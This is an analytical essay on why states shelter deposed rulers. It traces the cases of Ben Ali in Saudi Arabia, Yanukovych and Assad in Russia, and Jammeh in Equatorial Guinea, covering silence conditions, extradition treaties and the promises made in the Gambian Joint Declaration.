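Ben Ali had ruled Tunisia for twenty-three years when mass protests drove him out on 14 January 2011. President Nicolas Sarkozy refused to let him into France, and other countries reportedly turned him away too. His plane flew over Malta, refuelled in Sardinia and went on to Jeddah, according to Arab News. *Tunisia's Ben Ali finds refuge in Jeddah palace*, from Emirates 24/7, reports that the Saudis put him in a palace built for King Faisal, with soldiers at the gates.

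In February 2011, Tunisia's new government sent Saudi Arabia a formal request to extradite Ben Ali, the ousted president. JURIST's *Tunisia seeks extradition of ousted president* (2011) reported the request and the charges, which included money laundering, possession of unlicensed weapons, and committing and inciting manslaughter. In June, a Tunisian court tried him and his wife in their absence and convicted them of embezzlement and misuse of state funds.

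By January 2012 Ben Ali was a defendant in eighteen trials. In one of them, a military tribunal in Tunis was trying him over the killing of 43 protesters and the wounding of 97, and he faced a possible death sentence. The head of the tribunal told the court that Tunisia had twice asked Saudi Arabia to extradite him and had received no reply, according to SBS News' *Saudi 'ignores request to extradite Tunisian dictator'* (2012).

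The following month Tunisia's prime minister, Hamadi Jebali, was in Riyadh to meet Saudi leaders and businessmen. When a journalist at a press conference asked whether he would call for Ben Ali's return, he said that Saudi Arabia was "a strategic corner of our foreign policy" and that Tunisia would not sacrifice this for other reasons (Reuters, *Tunisia's Prime Minister Hamadi Al Jebali rules out asking Saudi Arabia to*, 2012). The president, Moncef Marzouki, said in a television interview that Tunisia would probably keep up the pressure, but that the Saudis had their own tradition and laws, and that he did not want to endanger the two countries' social and economic ties (Naharnet, *Tunisia Leader Says Riyadh Unlikely to Hand Over Ben Ali*).

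A Tunisian court sentenced Ben Ali to life in prison for the murder of protesters. Kubota and colleagues record that he died of cancer in September 2019 without having returned. Saudi Arabia seems to have suffered almost no consequences for refusing to surrender him. Tunisia needed good relations more than Saudi Arabia did, so its new government had few threats or incentives to use.

### The silence condition

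Saudi Arabia sheltered Ben Ali on much the same terms as Amin. Mustafa Alani, an analyst at the Gulf Research Centre in Dubai, told Nahhas (2011) that Ben Ali had to accept "a long list of conditions" that barred him from politics and the media. The foreign minister, Saud al-Faisal, said on Saudi television that sheltering him must not lead to any activity in Tunisia from the kingdom (Daily News Egypt, *Saudi says Ben Ali barred from politics while in kingdom*). The Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi said Ben Ali was also not allowed to contact anyone in Tunisia (Ahram Online, *Saudi keeps blackout on ousted Tunisian president*, 2011).

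Alani told International Business Times that the Saudis grant humanitarian rather than political asylum. He said that a guest under humanitarian asylum may not engage in politics, leave the country without permission or meet anybody, and that Ben Ali would have to leave if he wanted to continue in politics.

Besides protecting the successor, these rules let the host take in a hated man while telling the people who overthrew him that it is not on his side. In one interview, Saud al-Faisal said that the kingdom supported the Tunisian people in reaching their goals and denied that it was interfering in their affairs. A host that let its guest plot could hardly say this, and the successor would have more reason to send agents after him or retaliate against the host. The silence condition makes the guest safer too, although it takes away what he may want most, a chance to plot his return.

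The Saudis also had to consider their own subjects. Diplomats told International Business Times that hosting an Arab autocrat overthrown by his own people was more sensitive than hosting earlier guests, because it drew attention to the kingdom's lack of democracy. When a reporter for the Pulitzer Center asked a man near Ben Ali's palace in June 2011 whether the neighbours ever saw him, he excused himself, saying it was "a political matter".

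The Saudis enforced the condition unevenly. Amin gave interviews from Jeddah in 1985 and in the 1990s and kept his villa. They excluded him for a few weeks in 1989 and reportedly confined him to Mecca, but these penalties followed attempts to return to Africa or send weapons there. In June 2011, after his first conviction, Ben Ali issued a statement claiming that he had flown to Jeddah only to take his family to safety and that the crew had left without him. The Saudis seem to have tolerated some public statements as long as the guest did nothing to regain power.

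### Testing the motives on Saudi Arabia

The Saudis say they shelter fallen rulers out of custom. Prince Turki bin Mohammed, a senior official at the foreign ministry, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that the royal family had followed Arab tradition since the state's founding by sheltering even leaders it did not particularly like. When someone asks for protection, he said, "You can't refuse". He pointed out that Ben Ali had not been an ally and had failed to support the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Ben Ali had also offended religious Saudis by restricting the veil and cracking down on Islamists at home.

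Some evidence supports this. Asharq Al-Awsat, a Saudi-owned newspaper, traces the practice back to King Abdulaziz, the founder of modern Saudi Arabia, who took in Rashid Ali al-Gaylani, an Iraqi politician whom Iraq's monarchy had driven out. Muhammad al-Badr, the last imam to rule North Yemen, came to Saudi Arabia later, after losing his throne in 1962. Khashoggi, who said he was unhappy about Ben Ali's arrival, complained that Saudis were "trapped by traditions". His complaint is better evidence than the official statements because he was not trying to make the decision look good.

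However, the custom has limits. Prince Turki only shook his head when the same reporter asked what would happen if Gaddafi sought asylum. Gaddafi had allegedly plotted in 2003 to assassinate Abdullah, then crown prince and king by 2011. The duty may still be real even if it excludes a man accused of trying to kill the host, but a ruler seeking refuge has to know its limits. Not all Muslims accepted that Islam required this kind of hospitality. Egypt Independent reported that reformists in Egypt's Muslim Brotherhood called on the Saudis to send Ben Ali home for trial and objected to sheltering criminals "under the name of Islam and humanity".

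Ben Ali's case is also weaker evidence of duty than Prince Turki suggested. Middle East Voices describes Ben Ali as a close personal friend of Prince Naif, the interior minister, and security chiefs can be on good terms even when their states are not. The friendship might explain the welcome, and might also mean that a trial in Tunis would have revealed things Naif preferred to keep quiet, but that is a guess. Amin's case is stronger evidence, since he had no obvious friend in power in 1980 and caused trouble for years.

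The other explanation for admitting Ben Ali is that it helped end the violence in Tunisia. Alani told Nahhas that the Saudis had acted "not out of sympathy" but to defuse the tension, because things would have got worse if Ben Ali had stayed. Prince Turki claimed that Ben Ali's flight had effectively ended his militia's campaign against the demonstrators. Byrnes argues on moral grounds that Tunisia perhaps owed the Saudis thanks, because at least fifty people had already died and a ruler who stayed and fought would have caused many more deaths.

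Ben Ali was already in the air when France turned him away, and several governments had refused him before Saudi Arabia let him land. Unless Riyadh had given him some earlier assurance, he did not leave Tunis because of a Saudi offer. By his own account, he had not meant to give up power. The Saudis may have done more to keep him out of Tunisia than to get him to leave. If every government had refused him, he might have flown home to an army and police force that did not yet know whom to obey.

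Saudi Arabia's role in Yemen was a clearer attempt to end a crisis. In 2011 the kingdom and its Gulf neighbours sponsored an accord under which President Ali Abdullah Saleh would hand over power, but he backed out of signing it three times. After a bomb wounded him on 3 June, the Saudis helped to fly him to a hospital in Riyadh, and the fighting in the Yemeni capital eased. Both conditions for this motive were present, since Yemen borders Saudi Arabia and Saleh still commanded forces there. But Saudi officials said they could not stop him from going home.

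Saudi Arabia had no crisis left to end by sheltering Idi Amin. Tanzanian forces had taken Kampala in April 1979, a year before diplomats saw him in Jeddah. There is also little sign that the Saudis wanted him as a bargaining chip. People close to Amin said he apparently believed the Saudis would use their influence to make him president again, but when he went to Africa to try to regain power himself, they barred him from the flight back to Saudi Arabia.

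The Saudi critic Mohammed al-Qahtani thought Ben Ali's welcome showed how closely Arab regimes cooperated. Solidarity between regimes may have played some part, but it does not explain Saudi Arabia's choice of guests very well. Sharif was an elected prime minister overthrown by a general, and Gaylani was the enemy of another monarchy.

Money is the easiest motive to rule out in Saudi Arabia's sheltering of Amin, because the Saudis paid him. The Pulitzer Center's reporter mentions a Tunisian rumour that Ben Ali brought 1.5 tons of gold with him, but even if he did, it would probably have made little difference to one of the world's richest oil states.

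### Marcos and Duvalier

Democracies have taken in dictators too, and two cases from 1986 show the wish to avert bloodshed more clearly. Ferdinand Marcos, the ruler of the Philippines, faced huge protests after a rigged election. The United States flew him to Hawaii to avoid a massive crackdown on the protesters, according to Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch. French and American diplomats persuaded Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to give up power in exchange for exile on the French Riviera, the kind of exile Krcmaric calls a "golden parachute".

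The outsiders acted while Marcos and Duvalier were still in their own countries and could have ordered their men to shoot. They got something in return for their hospitality, whereas the Saudis, on the available evidence, got nothing from Amin. The deals also fit the findings on where fallen rulers go, since Marcos went to his great-power ally and Duvalier went to Haiti's former coloniser.

The United States would have had reason to shelter Marcos in 1986 whether it was acting out of loyalty to a client or mainly wanted him to leave, so his case alone doesn't show which motive mattered. France turned Ben Ali away, although Nahhas describes it as one of his closest allies. A patron anxious to reassure its other clients should have admitted him, but one that mainly wanted him to leave no longer needed to, because he had already left. Sarkozy may have had other reasons, such as French public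 opinion, but the contrast with Marcos suggests that democracies shelter dictators more readily when doing so gets them to leave.

### After the crisis

A host that admits a ruler only to end a crisis has no reason to keep him once the crisis is over. Like the successor in an exit deal, it has already benefited from its promise and might gain by breaking it. But a government that expects more crises has reason to keep its word, because the next ruler it wants to remove will look at how it treated the last one. This applies to great powers and to regional ones such as Saudi Arabia, which was trying to persuade Saleh to leave office in the spring of 2011 while Tunisia was demanding that it hand over Ben Ali. Surrendering Ben Ali would have made Saleh harder to persuade.

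A patron that shelters a fallen ruler to reassure its other clients has reason to continue as long as it has clients who might leave. Russia, which according to Good Authority sheltered Askar Akayev of Kyrgyzstan for sixteen years and has since taken in Viktor Yanukovych and Bashar al-Assad, may still have this reason. A ruler kept as a bargaining counter usually loses value as he ages and his followers find other leaders, and he risks being handed over in a deal. A host that takes him in for his money may lose that reason when the money runs out, and a host's sympathy for him depends on who governs the country. A host with secrets to keep has a lasting reason to prevent his trial, but his death would also protect those secrets.

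Custom lasts longer as a motive because it does not require the guest to be useful. Amin outlived King Khalid, who had admitted him, and Ben Ali outlived King Abdullah, yet in both cases the next king went on sheltering the guest. Inertia may partly explain this. Once a guest has been in the country for ten years and keeps fairly quiet, leaving him alone requires no decision, while surrendering him means admitting that the kingdom's protection can lapse. Even a weak sense of duty may be enough to protect him as long as the government that replaced him cannot punish the host.

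In a democracy, the courts can also stop a person from being sent back to his old country, whatever the government's motives. In 2026, fifteen years after Sarkozy turned Ben Ali away, a Paris court refused to extradite his daughter, whom Tunisia wanted over alleged financial crimes. Al Jazeera's *French court denies extradition of ex-Tunisian President Ben Ali’s daughter* reported that Tunisia had not answered the court's request for guarantees of a trial by an independent and impartial court. The court might have allowed the extradition if Tunisia had given convincing guarantees.

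## Yanukovych and Assad in Russia

The two best-known deposed leaders sheltered by Russia, Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine and Bashar al-Assad of Syria, both had its backing while they were in power. When Russia took in Yanukovych, it was about to seize territory from the government that had replaced him. Assad's case is the better test of whether a patron keeps protecting a client who no longer has any power, because Russia has spent two years seeking good relations with Syria's new government.

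### Yanukovych

In November 2013 Yanukovych dropped a planned agreement with the European Union, and protesters occupied the centre of Kyiv. Russia offered him credit and cheaper gas. On 21 February 2014, the day after gunfire killed dozens of protesters, he signed a deal with opposition leaders that let him stay in office until an early election by December. The foreign ministers of Germany and Poland and a French diplomat signed as witnesses, while Russia's envoy declined to sign. None of the witnesses promised to act if the deal broke down, and much of the crowd rejected it. Yanukovych left Kyiv that night. Parliament voted to remove him the next day, and he made his way through eastern Ukraine and Crimea to Russia. President Vladimir Putin later said that he had ordered his security services to get Yanukovych out to save his life.

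Yanukovych became useful to Russia within days of fleeing Ukraine in February 2014. He had not resigned, and at a press conference in Rostov-on-Don on 28 February he insisted that he was still president. On 3 March Russia's ambassador to the United Nations showed the Security Council a letter in which Yanukovych asked Putin to send troops to restore order. Russian soldiers were already taking control of Crimea, and the letter allowed Russia to present this as help for a lawful president. His endorsement became much less useful after Russia annexed Crimea and Ukraine elected a new president in May. In March 2022, a week into Russia's full-scale invasion, the newspaper Ukrainska Pravda cited intelligence sources who believed that the Kremlin was preparing to restore him to the presidency. Any such plan depended on capturing Kyiv, which Russia failed to do.

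Ukrainian courts have convicted Yanukovych twice in his absence. In January 2019 a Kyiv court sentenced him to thirteen years in prison for treason and complicity in Russia's aggression, and his letter to Putin was central to the case. In April 2025 another Kyiv court gave him fifteen years for inciting desertion and organising an illegal border crossing, charges that arose from his escape. The letter had helped his host, but it also made returning home more dangerous for him and so left him more dependent on Russia.

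Russia gave Yanukovych a public platform in 2014 because it wanted to use him against his successors, whereas Saudi Arabia told the leaders it sheltered to keep quiet. His years of safety in Russia are weak evidence of how firmly it protects such guests, because Russia was already fighting Ukraine and had almost nothing to lose by refusing to hand him over.

### Assad's flight and the terms of his stay

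Russia had done far more for Assad than for Yanukovych. Its air force intervened in Syria's civil war in 2015, when his government seemed close to defeat, and without Russian help he would have fallen nearly a decade earlier, according to the Washington Examiner's *Syria’s death sentence for Assad puts new strain on revamped relationship* (2026). When the rebels attacked again in late November 2024, his army collapsed in less than two weeks. The rebels took Damascus, the capital, on 8 December, ending more than fifty years of his family's rule.

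Accounts of Assad's departure contradict each other. On 8 December, Russia's foreign ministry announced that he had decided to resign as president after talks with some of the other parties to the conflict, and had left instructions for a peaceful transfer of power. It said Russia had taken no part in the talks. Eight days later, a statement in Assad's name denied that he had ever considered stepping down or seeking refuge. According to the statement, he left Damascus early on 8 December for the Russian air base at Khmeimim, on the Syrian coast, to direct the fighting from there, and the Russians flew him out that evening when the base came under attack.

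The Russian account resembles an exit deal, but no terms have emerged, and Syria's new government has never behaved as if it had promised Assad anything. Assad's own account resembles Ben Ali's claim that he flew to Jeddah only to take his family to safety. On either account, Assad had almost nothing left to bargain with by the time he reached Moscow. If the Russians wanted an easy end to the war, they could have offered him refuge in November, when he still had an army he could order to stop fighting.

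In April 2025 Russia's ambassador to Iraq told Iran's state news agency that Assad had to observe "complete abstention from any media and political activity" during his stay, and that he had not broken this rule so far. According to Middle East Monitor's report on the interview, the ambassador also said that Putin had directly ordered asylum for Assad and his family and that the decision would not change.

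Russia has used this condition of silence, which the Saudis also imposed on Amin and Ben Ali, to reassure Damascus. Asked about extradition in January 2026, the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told Turkish journalists that anyone following Russia's internal affairs could see that Assad played no part in Syria's. He said that Moscow had taken Assad in purely on humanitarian grounds because of the danger of reprisals, according to Lenta.ru's *Лавров высказался об экстрадиции Асада* (2026). Yanukovych had also been in danger, by Putin's account, but nobody required him to keep quiet. Russia seems to decide how much its guests may say based on its relations with their successors.

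### What Syria has asked for

Ahmed al-Sharaa, the rebel leader who became Syria's president, told The New York Times in April 2025 that Syrian officials had asked the Kremlin in January to hand over Assad as a condition for letting Russian forces stay in Syria, and that Russia had refused. According to The New Times (2025), a Russian magazine, this was the first time the Syrian leadership had publicly acknowledged the request. Al-Sharaa said he was still open to further talks, and pointed out that Russia had a permanent seat on the Security Council. Middle East Monitor reported that he had made an official request himself in March.

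In September 2025 a Syrian court issued a warrant for Assad's arrest over the repression of the 2011 protests in the southern city of Daraa, where the uprising began. The charges included premeditated murder and torture leading to death, according to DCNews' *Rusia refuză să-l predea pe Bashar al-Assad autorităților siriene*. Al-Sharaa visited Putin in Moscow the following month and reportedly asked him in person to hand over Assad, again without success. He returned to Moscow on 28 January 2026. Putin's spokesman denied that the two presidents had discussed extradition, and Lavrov maintained that the question had not come up for a long time. At the January meeting, Putin stressed his support for the Syrian government's efforts to keep the country together, Kurdistan24's *لاوروف* (2026) reported.

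On 11 August 2026 the Fourth Criminal Court in Damascus sentenced Assad to death for war crimes and crimes against humanity. State television broadcast the session live. The court passed the same sentence on his brother Maher, who also lives in Moscow, and on their cousin Atef Najib, the only one of the three in the courtroom. The Washington Examiner suggests the trial had a political purpose, since hatred of Assad was nearly all that had united the rebels, and the new government has tried to keep the memory alive. If so, Assad's sentence serves much of al-Sharaa's purpose even though nobody can carry it out.

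Russia answered on 14 October, when Georgy Borisenko, a deputy foreign minister, told the Russian broadcaster RTVI that the asylum decision was "irrevocable" and that the authorities in Damascus understood this. UNN's *Russia refused to hand over Bashar al-Assad to Syria* (2026) notes that he did not say whether Syria was still asking for Assad's handover.

Syria may never have made a formal extradition request. The Jerusalem Post reported that neither government had announced one as of 23 August 2026, although an earlier report said al-Sharaa had made an "official request". Both reports may be right, because raising the matter with Putin is not a formal request. Under the two countries' extradition treaty, Syria's justice ministry has to send a file to the Russian prosecutor general, whose office must give reasons if it refuses. By asking only in private, al-Sharaa can avoid a public refusal,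 and Putin can avoid having to issue one. An unnamed diplomatic source in Damascus told The Media Line, the news agency that wrote the Jerusalem Post story, that Syria would eventually make the request, but that talks with Russia were about other things for now.

### The extradition treaty

Assad's own government signed the treaty in St Petersburg on 29 June 2022. Assad ratified it that year and Putin in April 2023. It has been in force since 5 June 2023, according to the Russian Supreme Court's register of extradition treaties, *Перечень многосторонних и двусторонних международных договоров Российской Федерации по вопросам выдачи лица* (2026), which still listed it ten days after the verdict.

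Under their extradition treaty, Russia and Syria each agree to hand over people the other wants to try or punish, if the offence carries at least a year in prison. The exception that matters most for Assad covers offences punishable by death. Russia must refuse extradition in such cases unless Syria gives a "sufficient guarantee" that it will not impose or carry out the death penalty, according to Vedomosti's *Путин внес на ратификацию в Госдуму договор с Сирией о выдаче преступников* (2023), published when Putin sent the treaty to parliament. The Jerusalem Post describes refusal as optional. The difference has little practical effect, because Russia decides whether a guarantee is sufficient.

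The exception depends on what punishment the offence can carry, so a prison sentence would not by itself have removed the obstacle. But Syria could easily have promised not to execute a man its court had sent to prison. Now al-Sharaa would have to promise not to carry out a death sentence that the country watched a judge pronounce. Outlook India notes that he might be able to do this without formally overturning the sentence. Because Assad was tried in absentia, Syria would also have to guarantee his right to a new trial. Mahmoud al-Hammam, a Syrian legal expert, told The Media Line that formal assurances on both points could, in principle, overcome the obstacles.

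For Assad, any assurance that he would not be executed would bring back the commitment problem. Once Assad was in a Damascus prison, al-Sharaa would have strong domestic reasons to let the execution go ahead, and only fear of Russia's reaction to stop him. Handing Assad over on these terms would replace Russia's shelter with an unusually weak guarantee, since Russia would just have shown that it valued good relations with Damascus more than it valued him.

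The treaty gives Russia several other ways to refuse extradition. It must refuse if it has good grounds to believe that Syria wants to punish someone for his political beliefs, or if the person is a Russian citizen, so it would have to refuse if it granted Assad citizenship. It may also refuse because of the person's age, health or personal circumstances. If Russia arrested Assad while waiting for Syria's papers, it would have to release him unless they arrived within sixty days.

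Russian law may prevent Assad's extradition altogether. CJAD's *Extradition*, part of a legal database at the University of Nottingham, translates the 2012 version of the code of criminal procedure, which forbids extraditing anyone to whom Russia has granted asylum because he might face persecution for his political views. Whether this covers Assad depends on the grounds for his asylum. Borisenko called it political asylum but said that Russia had granted it for humanitarian reasons, which could mean either persecution or simply the risk of a lynching.

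These rules would not stop the Russian government from handing over Assad if it wanted to. Putin ordered the asylum and could presumably withdraw it. The prosecutor general would then decide on the extradition request, and Assad could appeal, but a Russian court would be reviewing something that Putin wanted. The treaty is more useful to Russia as a polite excuse, because Moscow can tell Damascus that the obstacle is a clause both countries agreed to rather than a preference for Assad over al-Sharaa. Russia sheltered Yanukovych without this excuse, since Ukraine had abolished the death penalty in 2000.

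### The memorandum on the bases

Russia's main interest in the new Syria has been its two bases, the airfield at Khmeimim and the naval facility at Tartus. On 9 August 2026, two days before the court sentenced Assad, the Syrian foreign ministry announced a memorandum that settled the broad terms of their future after about a year and a half of negotiations. Syria takes over the civilian airport at Khmeimim and the fourth commercial berth at Tartus, and the military bases become joint training centres, according to Expert's *Сирия отказалась выплачивать России и Ирану долги времен Башара Асада*. The memorandum was to take effect after three months.

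Borisenko described the future sites as training and logistics centres for both armies, and La Nouvelle Tribune (2026) quotes him saying they would be partly shared. He did not answer when RTVI asked whether Russian troops would still control the bases alone, as they had under Assad. The two governments still have to settle the bases' final status in separate agreements, which Moscow hoped to conclude by the end of 2026.

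The timing suggests that Damascus had stopped making Assad's return a condition for Russia keeping its bases. In January 2025 it had demanded that Russia hand him over in return for letting its forces stay. Nineteen months later it agreed to a smaller Russian presence without getting him back, and then sentenced him to death in absentia. Ruslan Trad, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argued that al-Sharaa's government had concluded that punishing Russia for supporting Assad would do Syria more harm than good. Syria buys Russian wheat and fuel, and its army inherited Soviet and Russian equipment that needs Russian spare parts and expertise. Russia can also veto Security Council resolutions on Syria.

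Damascus has been reducing this dependence. It has looked into printing its banknotes in the United Arab Emirates and Germany, and has reportedly considered importing American crude oil. On 2 December 2026 its finance minister, Muhammad Yusr Barniyeh, told parliament that Syria would not repay Assad-era debts to Russia and Iran, which he called "odious debt". The World Bank put the Russian part at about $1.2 billion. Most of the loans had paid for oil and grain, according to Kommersant's *Власти Сирии отказались признавать долг Асада перед Россией*. In August, the Washington Examiner had listed this debt as one of the levers Russia could use against Syria.

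Russia is still courting al-Sharaa. Borisenko admitted in October that economic cooperation had stalled somewhat, but he hoped it would soon advance quickly. A new Russian ambassador, Dmitry Dogadkin, arrived in Damascus on 19 November, as Vesti.ru's *Новый посол РФ в Сирии прибыл в Дамаск* (2026) reported.

### Reputation or leverage

Russia shelters Assad even though it has no use for him and is courting Syria's new government, which wants to hang him. The usual explanation is that Russia wants to protect its reputation with other clients. The Washington Examiner argues that Russia appeals to autocrats partly because Putin will look after them if they fall. The rulers of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, who all depend on Moscow to some extent and face dangerous insurgencies, would notice if he sent Assad home to die. The newspaper adds that most analysts see almost no chance of extradition.

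If Russia shelters Assad to reassure its other clients, it should refuse to hand him over whatever Syria offers, and do so openly so that those clients hear about it. It should keep refusing even when relations with Damascus are good, and waver only if it has no clients left worth reassuring. It has no need to let Assad speak or plot, because other autocrats only want to know that he is safe.

Alternatively, Russia may be willing to surrender Assad for a large enough concession, and may have kept him because nobody has offered one. In that case, Moscow would probably avoid promises that would be embarrassing to break, and become more flexible when it had something important to lose in Syria. It could also use Assad to retaliate. If Damascus expelled the Russians, they could lift the condition that he stay silent and let him address his former officers, much as they let Yanukovych speak publicly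 in 2014.

The public record favours the view that Russia shelters Assad to protect its reputation. Russian officials have refused to hand him over since at least early 2025, and their language has hardened, from Lavrov's remark that nobody was raising the matter any more to Borisenko's "irrevocable". A government that hoped to trade Assad would have had little reason to rule that out publicly. But these statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because a government may also refuse in order to get a better offer. In addition, none of these officials gave the order that protects Assad, and they would also announce a reversal if Putin changed his mind.

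Russia's refusal to hand over Assad in January 2025 is better evidence that it did not see him only as a bargaining chip. Syria explicitly linked his return to Russia's bases when Russia had just lost its ally and could not know whether it would keep any foothold in the country. A host with no other reason to keep Assad would have been strongly tempted to trade him then. However, Russia may have guessed, correctly, that Syria was bluffing.

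Russia's later refusals to surrender Assad are weak evidence of how much it values protecting him, because Syria has let the Russians stay without getting him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bases are worth 100 to Russia, and that its chance of keeping them is 90 per cent if it shelters Assad and 100 per cent if it surrenders him. Surrendering him is then worth 10, and Russia will refuse if it values its reputation with other clients at more than that. If al-Sharaa could make his threat believable, so that the chance of keeping the bases while sheltering Assad fell to 20 per cent, surrendering him would be worth 80. Russia might still refuse, but it has not yet had to make that choice.

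Both readings can be true. A state may value its reputation highly and still give up a deposed leader if offered enough in return. Moscow would accept less if the governments of Mali or Niger collapsed, or if it decided that its clients cared less about refuge than about whether it could keep them in power, which it had failed to do for Assad. It would want more in return if a growing number of clients looked unsafe.

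The agreements on Russia's bases in Syria could be a harder test of its protection of Assad. If Syria again made his return a condition and was ready to expel the Russians, and Moscow gave up the bases rather than hand him over, it would be hard to argue that he is only a bargaining chip. If Moscow handed him over, autocrats elsewhere would learn that a patron may surrender them for something it wants more. Russia might also start with someone less important. Other members of the old regime have taken refuge there, including the former intelligence chief Hussam Luka, whom the BBC located in Moscow. Surrendering one of them would let Putin offer Damascus something while keeping his promise to Assad, whose treatment other rulers are watching, although those rulers' security chiefs might conclude that Russia would not protect them.

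The repudiated debt has so far not led Russia to soften its refusal or, as far as is publicly known, to let Assad speak. But he may need protection for a long time. He is 61 and Putin is 74, so the asylum may one day depend on a Russian president who did not order it.

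## Jammeh in Equatorial Guinea and the promises made to him

When Yahya Jammeh, who ruled Gambia from 1994 to 2017, went into exile, Equatorial Guinea gave him shelter and three international bodies published a declaration about how his successor should treat him. Assad also had a host, in Moscow, but no known promise from the people who had overthrown him. Nearly ten years have passed since Jammeh left, long enough to compare what the three bodies promised with what happened.

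### How Jammeh left

Jammeh had seized power in a coup and faced no serious challenge at the polls for two decades. On 1 December 2016 he lost an election to Adama Barrow, a former estate agent backed by a coalition of opposition parties. He accepted the result, but a week later he annulled the vote and ordered a new one. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), then a bloc of fifteen countries, sent several leaders to Banjul, the Gambian capital, to change his mind. When they failed, ECOWAS told him to give up power by midnight on 18 January 2017 or it would send in troops.

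Jammeh declared a state of emergency, but his foreign and finance ministers deserted him, and his defence chief eventually did too. On 19 January Barrow took the oath of office at Gambia's embassy in Senegal and asked for foreign help. ECOWAS said its force of 7,000 had entered Gambia from three directions, according to TRT World's *West African bloc tells Jammeh to cede presidency or face ouster*. ECOWAS then halted the advance to give Jammeh one more chance. The head of its commission, Marcel de Souza, told reporters that Jammeh would have to leave Gambia even if he stepped down, but could choose his country of exile, according to TRT World's *West African bloc hits pause on military action in Gambia*.

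The last mediators were the presidents of Guinea and Mauritania, Alpha Condé and Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, both longtime allies of Jammeh. After two days of talks, Jammeh flew out of Banjul late on 21 January, stopped briefly in Guinea and went on to Equatorial Guinea. He could hardly have won a war by then, and his only remaining bargaining power was that he could agree to leave without bloodshed or make the soldiers fight their way into the capital. According to the Senegalese government, about 45,000 people had already fled to Senegal since the start of the month.

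### Reading the Joint Declaration

The terms are in the fourteen-paragraph *Joint Declaration* of ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations, dated the day Jammeh left. The following terms matter most for his protection.

| Subject | What the three bodies undertook | Limit in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Jammeh's safety, dignity and rights | "Commit to work with" the Gambian government so that it ensures them | As Gambia's 1997 constitution and other laws provide |
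| Safety and rights of his family, ministers, officials, security men and supporters | The same, so that the government "fully guarantees" them | None |
| New laws | "Commit to work with" the government so that it passes none that conflict with the two promises above | None of its own |
| Property | "Commit to work with" the government to prevent seizures | Only property "lawfully belonging" to Jammeh, his family and his followers |
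| Countries that take him in | "Will work to ensure" that they do not suffer harassment, pressure or sanctions | They must not become "undue targets" |
| Return | "Will work with" the government so that he can come back whenever he chooses | In accordance with human rights law and his rights as a citizen and former head of state |
| The military operation | ECOWAS "will halt" it | None |

Six of the declaration's fourteen paragraphs contain the phrase "commit to work with the Government of The Gambia". This obliges the three bodies only to make an effort, so they would have kept their word even if Barrow's government harmed Jammeh after they had tried to dissuade it. The declaration set no penalty if Barrow's government ignored them, and appointed nobody to decide whether it had.

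Barrow did not promise anything himself either. The declaration says what his government should do, but his government was not one of the parties that issued it. Senegal's foreign minister, Mankeur Ndiaye, said the next day that Barrow had not known of the text before it was published. CNBC Africa's *No immunity deal agreed for Gambia's Jammeh* quotes Ndiaye's claim that Jammeh and his team had "concocted" a declaration that amounted to impunity, that nobody had signed it, and that no ECOWAS head of state had approved it.

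The UN's envoy for West Africa, Mohamed Ibn Chambas, gave journalists a milder account on the day Barrow was due to fly home. According to the *Transcription de la conférence de presse* from his office, UNOWAS, he called the text a political declaration and not a signed agreement, and said UN lawyers in New York had checked it so that nobody could read it as a licence for impunity. He added that it gave Jammeh no immunity and that no secret document existed. He and Ndiaye could both be right if Jammeh's side supplied a draft and others then added the limits. That would explain why several of the promises end with a reference to Gambian law, though neither man described the drafting in that much detail.

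The halt to the military operation was the only promise that depended entirely on the body that made it, ECOWAS, which did call off the attack. Its troops then entered Banjul to secure the country for Barrow, who asked for them to stay for six months. Reporters told Chambas that Mauritania considered this a violation of the declaration. The force is still in Gambia, and in September 2026 the country's vice-president described its stay as open-ended, according to The Point's *ECOMIG presence in Gambia remains open-ended, VP says*.

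ECOWAS therefore had some of what a credible guarantor needs, because it had soldiers in Gambia and Barrow wanted them there. It could have threatened to withdraw them if he went after Jammeh. But it had sent them to put Barrow in office, and there is no sign that it ever made the threat. Britain had also favoured one side in Zimbabwe, but it favoured the side giving up power, whereas ECOWAS favoured the successor, who had the least need of a guarantee.

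### Investigators, laws and courts

In December 2017 the Gambian parliament passed a law creating a Truth, Reconciliation and Reparations Commission to investigate the crimes of Jammeh's rule. The following month Barrow said that if the commission recommended a trial, Jammeh would face "the full force of the law" (Africanews, 2018). The commission heard testimony from nearly 400 people. It found that the state had killed between 240 and 250 people under Jammeh, and its 2021 report recommended prosecuting him and 69 others, according to Africanews' *Gambia appoints special prosecutor for Jammeh-era crimes* (2026). Jammeh refused to cooperate with the commission and has denied wrongdoing.

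Parliament passed further legislation in April 2024, for a special prosecutor and a special court. That December, ECOWAS, one of the three bodies that had committed themselves to Jammeh's security and rights, adopted the statute of a tribunal to try crimes committed under him, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *ECOWAS adopts statute of “hybrid” court to prosecute crimes*.

The promise about new laws ruled out only those that conflicted with rights Jammeh already had under Gambian law, and Chambas had said at the start that Gambian courts could prosecute acts that broke that law. On that reading, Jammeh's successor could set up a commission, a prosecutor and a court without breaking the promise. Jammeh's supporters can reasonably reply that a promise which allows all this hardly protects him.

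A lack of money has held the courts back more than the declaration has. The justice ministry announced in April 2026 that it had chosen Martin Hackett, a British lawyer, as special prosecutor, and he took his oath in May. By September his office had received five million dalasis, or roughly €60,000, for his salary, housing, security and other immediate needs, according to allAfrica's *Gambia* (2026). The ECOWAS tribunal has a statute but not enough funding. The Point's *Gambia's Special Tribunal needs funding to deliver justice, Justice Minister tells ICC* reported that the minister was still warning in October that the tribunal could not deliver justice without adequate funds.

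The constitution introduced under Jammeh's own rule is also a legal obstacle to trying him. A Gambian criminal court may try a former president for acts in office only if two-thirds of the National Assembly agree that a trial is in the public interest, as Bah explains in *Brody Says Jammeh Can Be Prosecuted In Banjul If Parliament Consents*. Barrow's allies in parliament voted down one replacement for that constitution, and the opposition rejected another. Albertus and Menaldo studied this kind of constitutional protection. The protection would not prevent a trial at the ECOWAS tribunal, which Reed Brody, an American lawyer who works with Jammeh's victims, would prefer.

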